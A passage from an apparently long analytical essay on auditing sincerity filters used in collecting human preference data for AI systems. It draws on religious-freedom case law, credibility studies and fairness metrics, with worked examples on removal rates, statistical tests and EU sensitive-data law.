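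Few claimants fail on sincerity, so overall success rates are a weak measure of whether judges believe some groups less than others. Suppose 93% of claimants pass on sincerity and 38% win overall, so about 41% of those who pass go on to win. If judges disbelieved members of one faith twice as often, 14% of the time instead of 7%, that faith's success rate would fall only to about 35%. This three-point gap is smaller than the five-point gap for Muslims that Heise and Sisk could not distinguish from chance.

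Equal success rates can hide a large disparity. Suppose the claimants from two faiths are all sincere. Judges believe 95% of the first group, and 40% of those believed win. Judges believe only 76% of the second group, but its members expect hostility and sue only when they have strong evidence, so 50% of those believed win. Both groups win 38% of their cases, although judges wrongly disbelieve the second group almost five times as often.

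Religious groups do not sue at equal rates. *Are Christians More Likely to Invoke RFRA—and Win—than Other Religions* cites an estimate that minority faiths brought more than half of all religious-freedom claims between 1981 and 1997 while making up about 16% of religious Americans. Majority faiths may need the courts less because legislators usually have their practices in mind. Decisions made before a dispute reaches court also affect who sues. At the Virginia hospitals, a member of a favoured religion whose exemption was granted had nothing to sue about, so a study of court outcomes would miss that advantage. Heise and Sisk argue that they examined every summarised decision rather than a sample, but those decisions still exclude disputes that never reached a judge.

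Preference data have a similar weakness. If contributors from one religion expect graders to dismiss their views, the least fluent may never sign up, and the rest may pass the sincerity filter at the normal rate.

In Wang's direct comparison of faiths, the gap is small, with courts judging 6.0% of Christian claimants insincere and 7.7% of all others. Because these rates rest on five findings against Christians and 16 against members of other groups, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about four points in favour of the others to eight points in favour of Christians. Wang says that two of the 21 findings of insincerity depended on whether a practice was central to the religion or required by it, which is a separate question from sincerity. Both involved Christian claimants, a Catholic archdiocese and a group of evangelicals. Without them, the Christian rate falls to 3.7%,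 about half the rate for everyone else, though this still rests on three cases.

Having a lawyer made a much larger difference. Courts found 19.0% of claimants without a lawyer insincere, compared with 2.4% of those with one. Wang's explanation is that lawyers know which words a complaint needs, and that judges often rejected unrepresented claimants for making "conclusory" statements. Lawyers may also turn away people they don't believe, so some of the gap could be a real difference in sincerity. Many of the unrepresented claimants were prisoners, and a dismissal for failing to state a claim can make it harder for a prisoner to sue again.

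A chatbot could help contributors explain the moral reasons for their ratings, much as a lawyer helps a client present a claim. It can add the missing step to "this is wrong because I am a Christian" so that a grader accepts the statement. Contributors who write without help would then risk being rejected by the grader, while those who use a chatbot would risk being flagged by the AI-text detector.

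### Accents and autism

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who speaks and who listens. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar (2010) had native English speakers listen to trivia statements and rate how likely each was to be true. Although the listeners knew the speakers were only passing on statements they had been given, they rated the statements as slightly less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. When the researchers told listeners that accents might affect their ratings, the listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar think that people mistake the effort of understanding for a sign that something is untrue.

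Evidence for the finding is mixed. André Souza and Arthur Markman (2013) found no effect of accent in a series of similar experiments, and neither did a 2017 study in Switzerland. Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) did find an effect for Polish-accented English, but it weakened after listeners had spent some time hearing the accent. The effect may be real but small, or it may depend on how used listeners are to foreign speech. These experiments also tested whether listeners believed a statement, and a listener can doubt a statement without doubting the speaker's sincerity.

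Alliyza Lim, Robyn Young and Neil Brewer (2022) found that viewers rated autistic speakers as more deceptive and less credible than non-autistic speakers. They filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults, and each of 1,410 viewers watched one. With only 30 autistic speakers, the result may not apply to autistic people in general, and watching a video interview is unlike most rating work.

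The medium seems to matter a great deal. Noah Sasson and colleagues (2017) found that people formed worse first impressions of autistic speakers from video and sound, but not from a transcript of the same words. They measured impressions such as likeability, not honesty, but their result suggests that a developer who vets contributors by video call could create a disparity that would not arise if graders saw only text. The result also fits the small gap that Chambers and Kelley found between autism forums and general ones.

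### Moderators and language-model judges

A developer could copy the *Ballard* rule with one line of instructions telling graders to decide whether a contributor holds a view, not whether the view is right or reasonable. This may not work, given Jackson's objection. Graders of moral reasons have even less evidence than jurors, who hear witnesses and cross-examination. A grader may see a single sentence. Contributors also seldom get a hearing or a written explanation, so errors that an appeals court might correct will usually go uncorrected.

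Assigning graders who share the contributor's faith might not solve the problem. Heise and Sisk found that claimants did much better before a judge of their own religion, with an odds ratio of 2.15, which would raise a 38% chance of winning to 57%. But shared faith can also make people stricter when they judge sincerity. In one case Heise and Sisk describe, a jail official refused a Catholic detainee a rosary, saying that he was Catholic himself and knew it was unnecessary. An appeals court rejected this reasoning. Similarly, a Catholic grader who thinks it is fine to comfort a mourner without mentioning God might dismiss a Catholic contributor's objection to doing so.

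A language model that reads only text avoids some human errors, such as reacting to an accent or a lack of eye contact, but it can still react to dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models, including GPT-4, passages in African American English or standard American English and asked for decisions about the writers. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English more often. The experiment tested judgments of guilt, not sincerity, and newer models may behave differently, but a model judging sincerity also has to draw a conclusion about a person from a few lines of writing.

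A human judge who distrusts Rastafarians affects the cases in one courtroom, and another claimant may get a different judge. If a developer uses one model to assess the sincerity of every reason, the same bias affects every contributor whose reason triggers it, and running the model again is unlikely to correct it. But an auditor can test a model on thousands of reasons that are identical except for the religion they mention, which nobody could do with a court.

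## Measuring a disparity: rates, ratios and error rates

An auditor can test whether a filter reacts to religion by swapping the religion in a written reason, but has to count real contributors to learn how many each group loses. The same counts can be used to calculate several measures, which sometimes support different conclusions about whether the filter is fair.

### Rates and the criteria they belong to

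Suppose group A has 1,000 contributors and group B has 200, and 10% of each group is insincere. A filter removes 60% of the insincere contributors in each group, but it also removes 4% of A's sincere contributors and 15% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, kept | 864 | 153 |
| Sincere, removed | 36 | 27 |
| Insincere, kept | 40 | 8 |
| Insincere, removed | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

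These counts give four rates, each of which matches a criterion from the literature on algorithmic fairness:

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Equal under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate (R) | removed ÷ everyone | 9.6% | 19.5% | Demographic parity |
| Wrongful removal rate (w) | sincere removed ÷ all sincere | 4% | 15% | Equal error rates |
| Missed-insincerity rate (m) | insincere kept ÷ all insincere | 40% | 40% | Equal error rates |
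| Precision of removal (P) | insincere removed ÷ all removed | 62.5% | 31% | Predictive parity |

Much of that literature concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A false positive in COMPAS is a defendant labelled high-risk who does not reoffend, and in a sincerity filter it is a sincere contributor whom the filter removes. Demographic parity, in the notation of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), means that Pr(removed | group) = Pr(removed). Equal error rates, called "error rate balance" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), mean that w and m are each the same in every group. Predictive parity means that removed people are equally likely to be insincere in every group. The example's filter misses insincere people equally often in both groups, but the other three rates differ between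 the groups.

Auditors usually condense a pair of rates into a ratio:

pass-rate ratio = (1 − R_B) / (1 − R_A) = 0.805 / 0.904 = 0.89

removal-rate ratio = R_B / R_A = 0.195 / 0.096 = 2.0

wrongful-removal ratio = w_B / w_A = 0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75

### Why the pass-rate ratio looks mild

The pass-rate ratio comes from American employment law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares each group's pass rate with the highest group's, and treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The example's filter has a ratio of 0.89, which is above that threshold, although it removes sincere members of B almost four times as often as sincere members of A.

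Most contributors pass most filters, so both pass rates are close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. A filter that removed nobody from A could remove a fifth of B before the ratio fell to 0.8. The removal-rate ratio behaves in the opposite way:

| Removed from A | Removed from B | Pass-rate ratio | Removal-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.95 | 10 |
| 9.6% | 19.5% | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 1.2 |
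| 80% | 90% | 0.50 | 1.1 |

Real filters show the same pattern. In the student survey by Braitman and colleagues, Black students failed attention checks at twice the rate of others, but the pass-rate ratio was still 0.88. For the autism forums that Chambers and Kelley studied, the pass-rate ratio would be 0.995. But a removal-rate ratio can make a trivial gap look alarming. If a filter removes one person in 1,000 from A and two in 1,000 from B, the ratio is 2.0 and hardly anyone is affected. An auditor should therefore report both removal rates and the gap between them, which is 9.9 percentage points in the earlier example.

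The removal-rate ratio still understates the harm to sincere people. With *i* as the share of a group that is insincere, the earlier formula for attention checks becomes

R = i(1 − m) + (1 − i)w

In both groups, the first term is 6 points, the insincere people correctly caught. The second term is 3.6 points for A and 13.5 for B, a ratio of 3.75. Adding 6 points to both lowers the ratio to 2.0.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. All 22 Latine contributors to DICES-350 passed the filter, so their pass rate was 100%. The pass-rate ratio for Black contributors is 0.79 when compared with Latine contributors, just below four-fifths, but 0.95 when compared with white contributors. The lower ratio depends on a chance result in a small group, and the removal-rate ratio against that group is undefined because its removal rate is zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara,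 Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each group with everyone outside it.

### If one group really has more insincere members

Suppose instead that 20% of B are insincere, perhaps because fake accounts often claim membership. The filter still catches 60% of the insincere and wrongly removes 4% of sincere people in both groups. It now removes 9.6% of A and 15.2% of B, and its precision is 62.5% in A and 79% in B. Sincere people are equally likely to be removed in both groups, but the filter violates demographic parity and predictive parity.

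Fixing either violation would make the error rates unequal. To bring B's removal rate down to 9.6% without changing its wrongful removal rate, the filter would have to catch only 32% of B's insincere members. A filter that still caught 60% of them would remove 12% of B even if it never removed a sincere member. To bring precision in B down to 62.5%, the filter would have to catch only 27% of B's insincere members or wrongly remove 9% of its sincere ones.

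Chouldechova's equation, rewritten for filters, explains why:

w = [i / (1 − i)] × [(1 − P) / P] × (1 − m)

If P and m are the same in both groups but *i* differs, w must differ. This settled part of a public dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the software satisfied predictive parity. Both were right, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so any tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

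Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for scores such as an AI-text detector's probabilities. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal shares of insincere people or the scores predict perfectly. Calibration requires that, in each group, 30% of people with a score of 30% are insincere, and likewise for every other score. The two balance conditions require that sincere people have the same average score in both groups, and that insincere people do too.

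A little algebra shows the reason. Let *x* be the average score of insincere people and *y* that of sincere people. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of insincere people:

ix + (1 − i)y = i

If *i* is 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the shares are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

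These theorems apply only if the groups differ in sincerity. In the original example, both groups were 10% insincere, so the filter could have satisfied every criterion at once. To excuse a disparity by citing the theorems, a developer would need independent evidence, beyond removal rates, that B's members are less sincere.

### One standard, unequal results

Precision may be the easiest error measure to audit, because the auditor needs to investigate only the people the filter removed. Economists call a comparison of precision across groups an outcome test. If the people removed from B are insincere less often than those removed from A, the filter apparently removed people from B on weaker evidence.

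Precision can differ between groups even when a filter applies the same cut-off to everyone, because it is an average over everyone removed, including people far above the cut-off. This is the infra-marginality problem, which Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) illustrate with police searches in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Their numbers also work for a filter. Suppose members of A have either a 1% or a 75% chance of being insincere, members of B have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and the filter removes anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Precision is then 75% in A and 50% in B. Fairness in their sense depends on how the filter treats people at the margin, where a little more evidence would change the decision, but precision mostly reflects people elsewhere.

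Adding removal rates does not solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical situations. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches respectively. But police search red drivers on weaker evidence in one situation, and blue drivers in the other. Their threshold test estimates the cut-offs and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments, and differences between the departments helped the model separate the cut-offs from the spread of risk. Few rating projects have nearly that much data, or learn afterwards which raters were insincere.

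Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the objection to error rates. Suppose a filter accurately sorts contributors into suspicious and unsuspicious ones, and in both groups 60% of the suspicious contributors and 5% of the unsuspicious ones are insincere. The filter removes all the suspicious contributors, who make up 10% of A and 20% of B. Precision is 60% in both groups, but the wrongful removal rate is 4.5% in A and 9.5% in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel would consider this filter fair because it treats people with the same evidence against them the same way. They therefore think the impossibility theorems mostly show that several flawed criteria conflict with each other.

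That defence is strong for a bank or a court, which decides about individuals, but weaker for preference data, which the developer collects to learn what people think. If the filter removes twice the share of sincere members from B as from A, the data underrepresent B's views, even if everyone faced the same cut-off. The wrongful removal rate is therefore the most useful of these rates for an audit, whether or not anyone is to blame for the gap.

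The wrongful removal rate, which is a false-positive rate, can still mislead. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false-positive rates by making predictions about black defendants worse, until those predictions were barely better than chance. The rate also changes with recruitment. If the developer in the original example recruited another 180 sincere members of B who write fluent English, and the filter kept them all, B's wrongful removal rate would fall from 15% to 7.5%, even though the filter would still remove the same 27 people.

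### People, judgements and weights

The rates so far count each person once, but contributors supply different numbers of judgements. If ten of B's 200 members supplied half of B's judgements and a filter removed only those ten, B would lose 5% of its people and 50% of its data. Counting only people would also miss answers that a filter deletes from accounts it leaves open. An auditor should calculate the removal rate for both people and judgements.

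In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images are, filtering removed similar shares of annotators and ratings. The researchers removed people who rated the same image inconsistently or gave almost every image the same rating, as well as individual answers that came too fast. This cut the number of annotators from 145 to 129 (11%) and the number of ratings from 99,901 to 87,836 (12%). These figures are for the whole dataset, and the two shares could differ more within a group.

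Zhang and colleagues assessed quality both for each person and for each "queue" of 500 annotators from one country and language. If a developer discarded or down-weighted a whole queue, everyone in that language group would be affected, and this might not appear in a log of individual failures.

For filters that reduce weights, the pass rate is replaced by the retained weight, which is the sum of a group's weights after filtering divided by the sum before. Suppose the developer in the original example halves the weight of flagged contributors instead of removing them. A retains 95.2% of its weight and B retains 90.3%, a ratio of 0.95. Sincere members of A lose 2% of their weight and those of B lose 7.5%. These losses are half what they would be under removal, but the wrongful-removal ratio is still 3.75, so the filter is no more even-handed towards sincere members.

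When the scale of the weights is arbitrary, as when a program doubles everyone's weight, the auditor can compare each group's share of the total weight with its share of contributors. In the example, B makes up 16.7% of contributors. Its share of the weight falls to 15.9% if the developer halves the weights of flagged contributors and to 15.1% if the developer removes those contributors.

### Chance and small groups

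Some of any gap may be luck. The usual check, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies to medical software, divides the gap between two rates by its standard error. If R is the removal rate for everyone together and n is the number of people in a group,

z = (R_B − R_A) / √[R(1 − R)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

In the original example, R is 11.25% and z is about 4.0. If the true removal rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance in less than one in 10,000 audits. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, z would be 1.3, and a gap this large would arise by chance in about one audit in five.

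A ratio of selection rates does not reflect sample size. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, women would have had the higher hiring rate. They rightly consider the larger firm's gap more meaningful, but even there, a chi-squared test gives about a one-in-ten probability of a gap at least this large under equal treatment.

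A significant gap in removal rates also doesn't show whether sincere people fared differently across groups. In the altered example they fared equally, but z is still 2.4, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

The test assumes that its units are independent, so it should count people rather than judgements. If each member of B gives 100 judgements and the filter's decisions on one person's judgements have a correlation of 0.3, then B's 20,000 judgements carry about as much information as 650 independent ones. An auditor who entered 20,000 into the formula would find a significant difference in almost every comparison.

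An auditor needs a larger group to detect a smaller gap. If A is five times the size of B, the auditor needs about 110 members of B for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between removal rates of 9.6% for A and 19.5% for B. If B's true rate were 12%, the auditor would need about 1,500. Many religious and disability groups will have far fewer members than that in a typical dataset, so "no significant difference" will often mean only that the group was too small for the auditor to detect one.

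Ferrara and colleagues address this with two tests. If at least 30 people in each group passed and at least 30 did not, they use a test much like the one above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method. They start from a flat prior, which treats every combination of rates as equally plausible, and update it with the counts. They then draw many possible pairs of rates and report the range that contains 95% of the gaps between the two rates, counting the disparity as real if that range excludes zero.

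They also calculate how large a group must be for an audit to be useful. When 30% of people overall get the bad outcome, a group of ten needs at least six bad outcomes to show a disadvantage. When 90% do, a group needs at least 35 people to show a disadvantage, even if all of them get the bad outcome. A typical filter removes a far smaller share. If it removes 11% overall, a group of ten needs four removals, by a simple binomial calculation.

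A flat prior is a poor choice when removals are rare, because it has the same effect as adding one removed and one kept person to each group. If a filter removes one of ten people in a small group, the estimate rises from 10% to 17%, while the estimate for a group of 1,000 with the same removal rate hardly changes. This biases the method towards finding that filters remove people in small groups at higher rates. Ferrara and colleagues allow a prior based on earlier results, which an auditor could take from previous projects.

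Large datasets have the opposite problem, because even a harmless gap becomes statistically significant. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. In the original example, an ordinary normal approximation gives 95% confidence that the gap is larger than 5.04 points, so the filter only just exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, even though the same data gave a z of 4.0.

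### Many groups at once

An auditor who runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the filter treats all the groups equally. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each group would need a p-value below 0.0025. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real disparities.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. As *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k groups. For five groups with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30 and α at 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags three groups, while Bonferroni would flag one. In exchange, the auditor accepts that up to 5%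 of flags will be false on average.

How strict a test should be depends on how its result will be used. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, think it is worse to declare a biased system fair than to flag a fair one. When they audited COMPAS for 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, they allowed up to 10% of flags to be false, but they set a stricter standard for declaring that a system treats every group adequately. Tang and colleagues stress the harm of a wrong accusation and recommend a strict test for formal findings and a more sensitive one for early warnings. A developer who checks a filter before training has good reason to prefer the sensitive test, because a false alarm only means rechecking the log.

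Testing one attribute at a time can miss a disparity altogether. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that favours black men and white women and so looks fair by race and by gender. A sincerity filter could do the same with religion and language. Imagine 100 contributors in each of these groups:

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers | Both |
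|---|---|---|---|
| Christians removed | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Muslims removed | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that if removal rates are equal across all intersections of the attributes, they are also equal across the groups within each single attribute.

Auditors cannot check every possible group. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, most of them nearly empty. Kearns and colleagues add that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, so auditors must choose the groups before looking at the results. Their measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. This weighting keeps tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it counts a 10-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of contributors as only 0.1 points. Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection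 that this may leave small groups unprotected, which would defeat the purpose of an audit concerned with minority religions.

### Whether the moral verdict changes

A developer filters data to get a better answer, so the most important outcome is the filter's effect on that answer. As the earlier example of a religious minority showed, a filter can eliminate a narrow majority even if it removes people regardless of how they answered. In the original A and B example, this happens if 42.5% of A's sincere members and 90% of B's judge a chatbot reply to be wrong, because filtering lowers the overall share who judge it wrong from 50.4% to 49.6%.

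The change has three parts. Let *s* be B's share of the sincere contributors and *p* the share of a group that judges the reply wrong, with a prime marking values after filtering:

change = (s′ − s)(p_B − p_A) + s′(p′_B − p_B) + (1 − s′)(p′_A − p_A)

The first part comes from B's smaller share and accounts for the whole 0.8-point fall here. This part could not exceed 1.6 points in this example, even if the groups disagreed completely, because B's share falls only from 16.7% to 15.0%. The other two parts arise when the filter removes people with particular opinions within a group. If all 63 sincere people it removed had judged the reply wrong, the overall figure would fall to 47.3%. Of that 3.1-point drop, 2.0 points would come from removing dissenters in A, because A is large.

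A filter could therefore reverse a verdict even if it removed the same share of every group, and very unequal removal rates might change nothing on questions where the groups agree. An auditor can calculate each verdict with and without the filter, then repeat the comparison, removing the same number of people at random. In the example, removing 63 sincere people at random would typically shift the figure by about 0.4 points. A 3.1-point shift is far outside the range expected from random removal, while a 0.8-point shift is at its edge.

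This needs no sincerity labels, but it cannot show which version of the verdict is right, because pranksters might have produced the original majority. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) instead tested whether cleaning the data improved classifiers. It removed judgements that fitted poorly with the rest from three datasets labelled for moral content, and the classifiers trained on all three improved. The paper warns that such removals could fall on particular demographic groups. A rise in accuracy would not reveal this if the same groups' answers were also missing from the test data.

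The auditor can also check whose opinions the combined label reflects. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well individual annotators agreed with the combined label. Agreement scores averaged 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and neither these differences nor those between men and women were significant. An auditor could calculate these scores before and after filtering, using everyone's original answers both times, to see whether the filter had moved the combined label away from one group.

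Removing very few votes can change a close result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which chatbot ranked first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, dropping two of 57,477 human votes was enough. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355.

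These are worst cases, and most of the questions were not about morality. A filter that removed votes at random would almost never remove those two, but an agreement-based filter is designed to find votes like them. Both recorded a win for a model ranked around 44th over one of the two best, and a language model that reviewed them judged them atypical. Bradley–Terry, the statistical model that produces the rankings, is also used to train many reward models. An auditor could therefore use this method on moral comparisons to find the judgements that decide a close verdict, then check whether the filter removed them and who made them.

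## Finding out who belongs to which group and who was sincere

The calculations so far assumed that an auditor knows each contributor's group and whether each contributor was sincere. Most projects keep incomplete records of group membership, and nobody can record sincerity directly. A mistake about either can lead the auditor to report a false disparity or miss a real one.

### Labels that come too late

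A question about religion or disability is of little use to an auditor if it comes after the filter. Suppose 1,000 people start a rating task, the filter removes 100 of them, and the developer then asks the remaining 900 about their religion. Fifty say they are Muslim. The log can't show whether the filter removed 0% of Muslims (if none of the 100 were Muslim), 67% (if all of them were, making 100 out of 150), or some share in between.

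TISP, the 68-country survey, has this gap for religion. Mede and colleagues also count 94,966 people who never finished, but this figure combines people who failed a check, people who gave up, and people who arrived after the quota for their age and gender had filled. An auditor would have to separate these groups before calculating a removal rate.

Asking everyone at the start also has a drawback, because bots and skimmers answer the question too, and their descriptions of themselves are no more reliable than their other answers. A profile that contributors filled in when they joined a platform avoids both problems, although some people may have adjusted theirs to qualify for more work.

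Some sincere people leave questions about their age or gender blank. *Are You a Boy or a Girl?* (Heinz, Költő and colleagues, 2023) studied 54,833 adolescents in six countries, 98% of whom gave both. It suggests that some of the other 2% feared being identified and that some did not fit the options. Researchers can also exclude respondents after collecting the data. Mede and colleagues left 2,388 people out of the weighted version of their data who had not given their gender, age or education, or had given a gender other than male or female. The weights rely on United Nations population figures, which have no totals for other genders, so an auditor who used the weighted file would find no respondents of other genders.

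### Guessing membership from a proxy

If nobody asked people which group they belong to, an auditor can guess from a proxy such as a surname or a postcode. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race from surnames and neighbourhoods, because most lenders are not allowed to ask about it. Chambers and Kelley used posting in an autism forum as a proxy for being autistic.

Let *b* be the share of people labelled B who really belong to B, and *a* the share of people labelled A who really belong to A. If the proxy's mistakes have nothing to do with whom the filter removes, then

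observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

In the previous section's main example, the filter removed 19.5% of B's 200 members and 9.6% of A's 1,000. A proxy that correctly labels 160 members of B but mislabels 100 members of A would give removal rates of 15.7% and 10.0%. The gap shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.7, mainly because only 62% of the people labelled B belong to B. An auditor who obtains true labels for a small sample can estimate *a* and *b* and correct the error.

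This correction fails if the proxy and the filter depend on the same thing. For example, an auditor might use software to guess each contributor's religion from their written reasons, and the software might identify only the half of a religious group who mention their faith. If the filter removes 30% of that half and 5% of the other half, the group's true removal rate is 17.5%, but the auditor would measure 30%.

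### Religion, class and disability across countries

Even an honest answer about religiosity can mean different things in different places. TISP asked people to place themselves between "not religious at all" and "very strongly religious" but did not ask which religion they followed. Mede and colleagues cite studies in which more religious people in Western countries trusted science less, while studies elsewhere, where Islam may shape religiosity, found the opposite. If an audit pooled religious people worldwide, these patterns could cancel out.

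Asking people to name their religion raises other problems. Our churchgoer may have grown up Catholic and now attend Pentecostal services, and many people in Japan take part in Buddhist and Shinto rites without calling themselves religious. An auditor has to decide whether belief, affiliation or practice matters most for each filter. For example, belief matters when a grader dislikes religious language, and practice matters when a time limit clashes with prayers.

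For class, TISP collected household income in local currency and converted it to dollars at the day's exchange rate, which ignores differences in the cost of living. The researchers deleted 2,457 income values, about 3% of the sample, because 1,365 were zero or negative and the rest were implausibly extreme. Many were surely mistakes, but the rule would also delete a true income of zero. Education is easier to compare but crude. Several national samples contained nobody without schooling, so the researchers merged "no education" with "primary education" when they calculated weights.

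A yes-or-no question about disability misses people with dyslexia, depression or chronic pain who do not call themselves disabled. The Washington Group, a United Nations body that works on disability statistics, instead recommends asking how much difficulty people have with seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, looking after themselves and communicating. Answers to these questions are easier to compare between countries, but the questions could still miss dyslexia, which may affect response times or fluency scores more than difficulty walking does.

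### What European law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of some kinds of sensitive data unless an exception applies. The list, as quoted by the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026), covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, some biometric data, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data, according to the European Disability Forum, EDF (2026). The list does not include class or native language, although a person's language can reveal ethnic origin. A moral reason can reveal religious belief, so a developer who stores our churchgoer's explanation may hold sensitive data before asking her anything about herself.

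Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and a project that recruits its own contributors can ask for it. But people who expect bad treatment because of their religion or disability may be the most likely to refuse, which would bias the audit.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), created another route when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that develop or use other AI systems and models. The use must be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed only that it be necessary, but the Council and Parliament raised the standard, according to the law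 firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Article 4a sets six conditions, each of which would affect an audit:

| Condition | Likely effect on an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The developer must first consider whether anonymous counts would do |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymisation | The developer has to keep labels apart from names |
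| Controlled and documented access | Only a few authorised staff can run the audit |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | An outside auditor may have to send in code and receive only totals |
| Deletion once the developer has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends | The developer may be unable to retest the same contributors after changing the filter |
| A written record of why the use was strictly necessary | The developer must justify each label it uses |

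Outside the high-risk category, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law does not settle whether a filter that underrepresents one faith's moral views would meet this condition. Article 4a does not oblige these companies to look for bias.

EDF agrees that developers must find and correct bias against disabled people, but it objects that the new rule lets companies use disability data without consent and largely decide for themselves when they need it. It also doubts that a ban on reuse will work if nobody checks. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the AI Act more practical but warned against weakening personal data protection. EDF's objection is particularly strong for preference data, because developers or their vendors are already in contact with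 contributors and can ask for their consent, which would be much harder for a bank auditing old loan records.

Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a plan to amend the GDPR itself, including a new ground for processing sensitive data in AI systems. The plan was still a proposal as of a Council of the European Union note dated 22 June 2026.

### People who claim a group they do not belong to

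Self-reported labels are least reliable for small groups, because a few people who tick the wrong box can make up much of the group. Blatte and Schaffner's 2022 election survey of 60,000 people shows how large the problem can be. Of the 839 respondents who identified as transgender, 240 (29%) contradicted themselves on abortion, policing or both, three times the rate in the whole sample.

Among people who identified as transgender and said they had voted in 2020, the contradictors were also more likely to report voting for Donald Trump. His share was 18% among those who never contradicted themselves, 34% among those who did so once and 45% among those who did so twice. Removing all the contradictors widened Joe Biden's lead in the group from 59 points to 69. Among Hispanic respondents, a much larger group, the same step changed Trump's share by only 1.8 points.

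Blatte and Schaffner do not conclude that all 240 had claimed a false identity. In the survey as a whole, contradictors were younger, less educated and less interested in politics, and some transgender people with those traits may have misread a question. Removing those people would make the group look more united than it is. Some people who claimed a false identity would probably remain after the contradictors were removed, since a person who answered at random would contradict themselves at least once only 44% of the time. If a developer used contradictions as a sincerity filter, the pass-rate ratio for apparently transgender contributors would be about 0.79, and nobody could tell how much of that disparity involved transgender people.

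Some contradictions may even be deliberate. In a separate 2021 experiment, the researchers asked people from the general sample who had supported both more and less police spending whether they had meant to, and 53% said yes. Blatte and Schaffner emphasise the 47% who took their answers back. However, if all 546 people asked had flipped a coin, a result this far from 50% would not be unusual. The 53% could include people with an odd but sincere position, people who say yes to everything and people who were still not reading.

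A constructed example shows how far false claims can mislead an audit. Suppose 10,000 contributors include 100 true members of a small group, all sincere, and 500 people who click at random. The clickers choose from a list of 20 groups, so 5% of them claim to belong to the small group. A perfect filter removes every clicker and nobody else.

| | Claim membership | Do not claim it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
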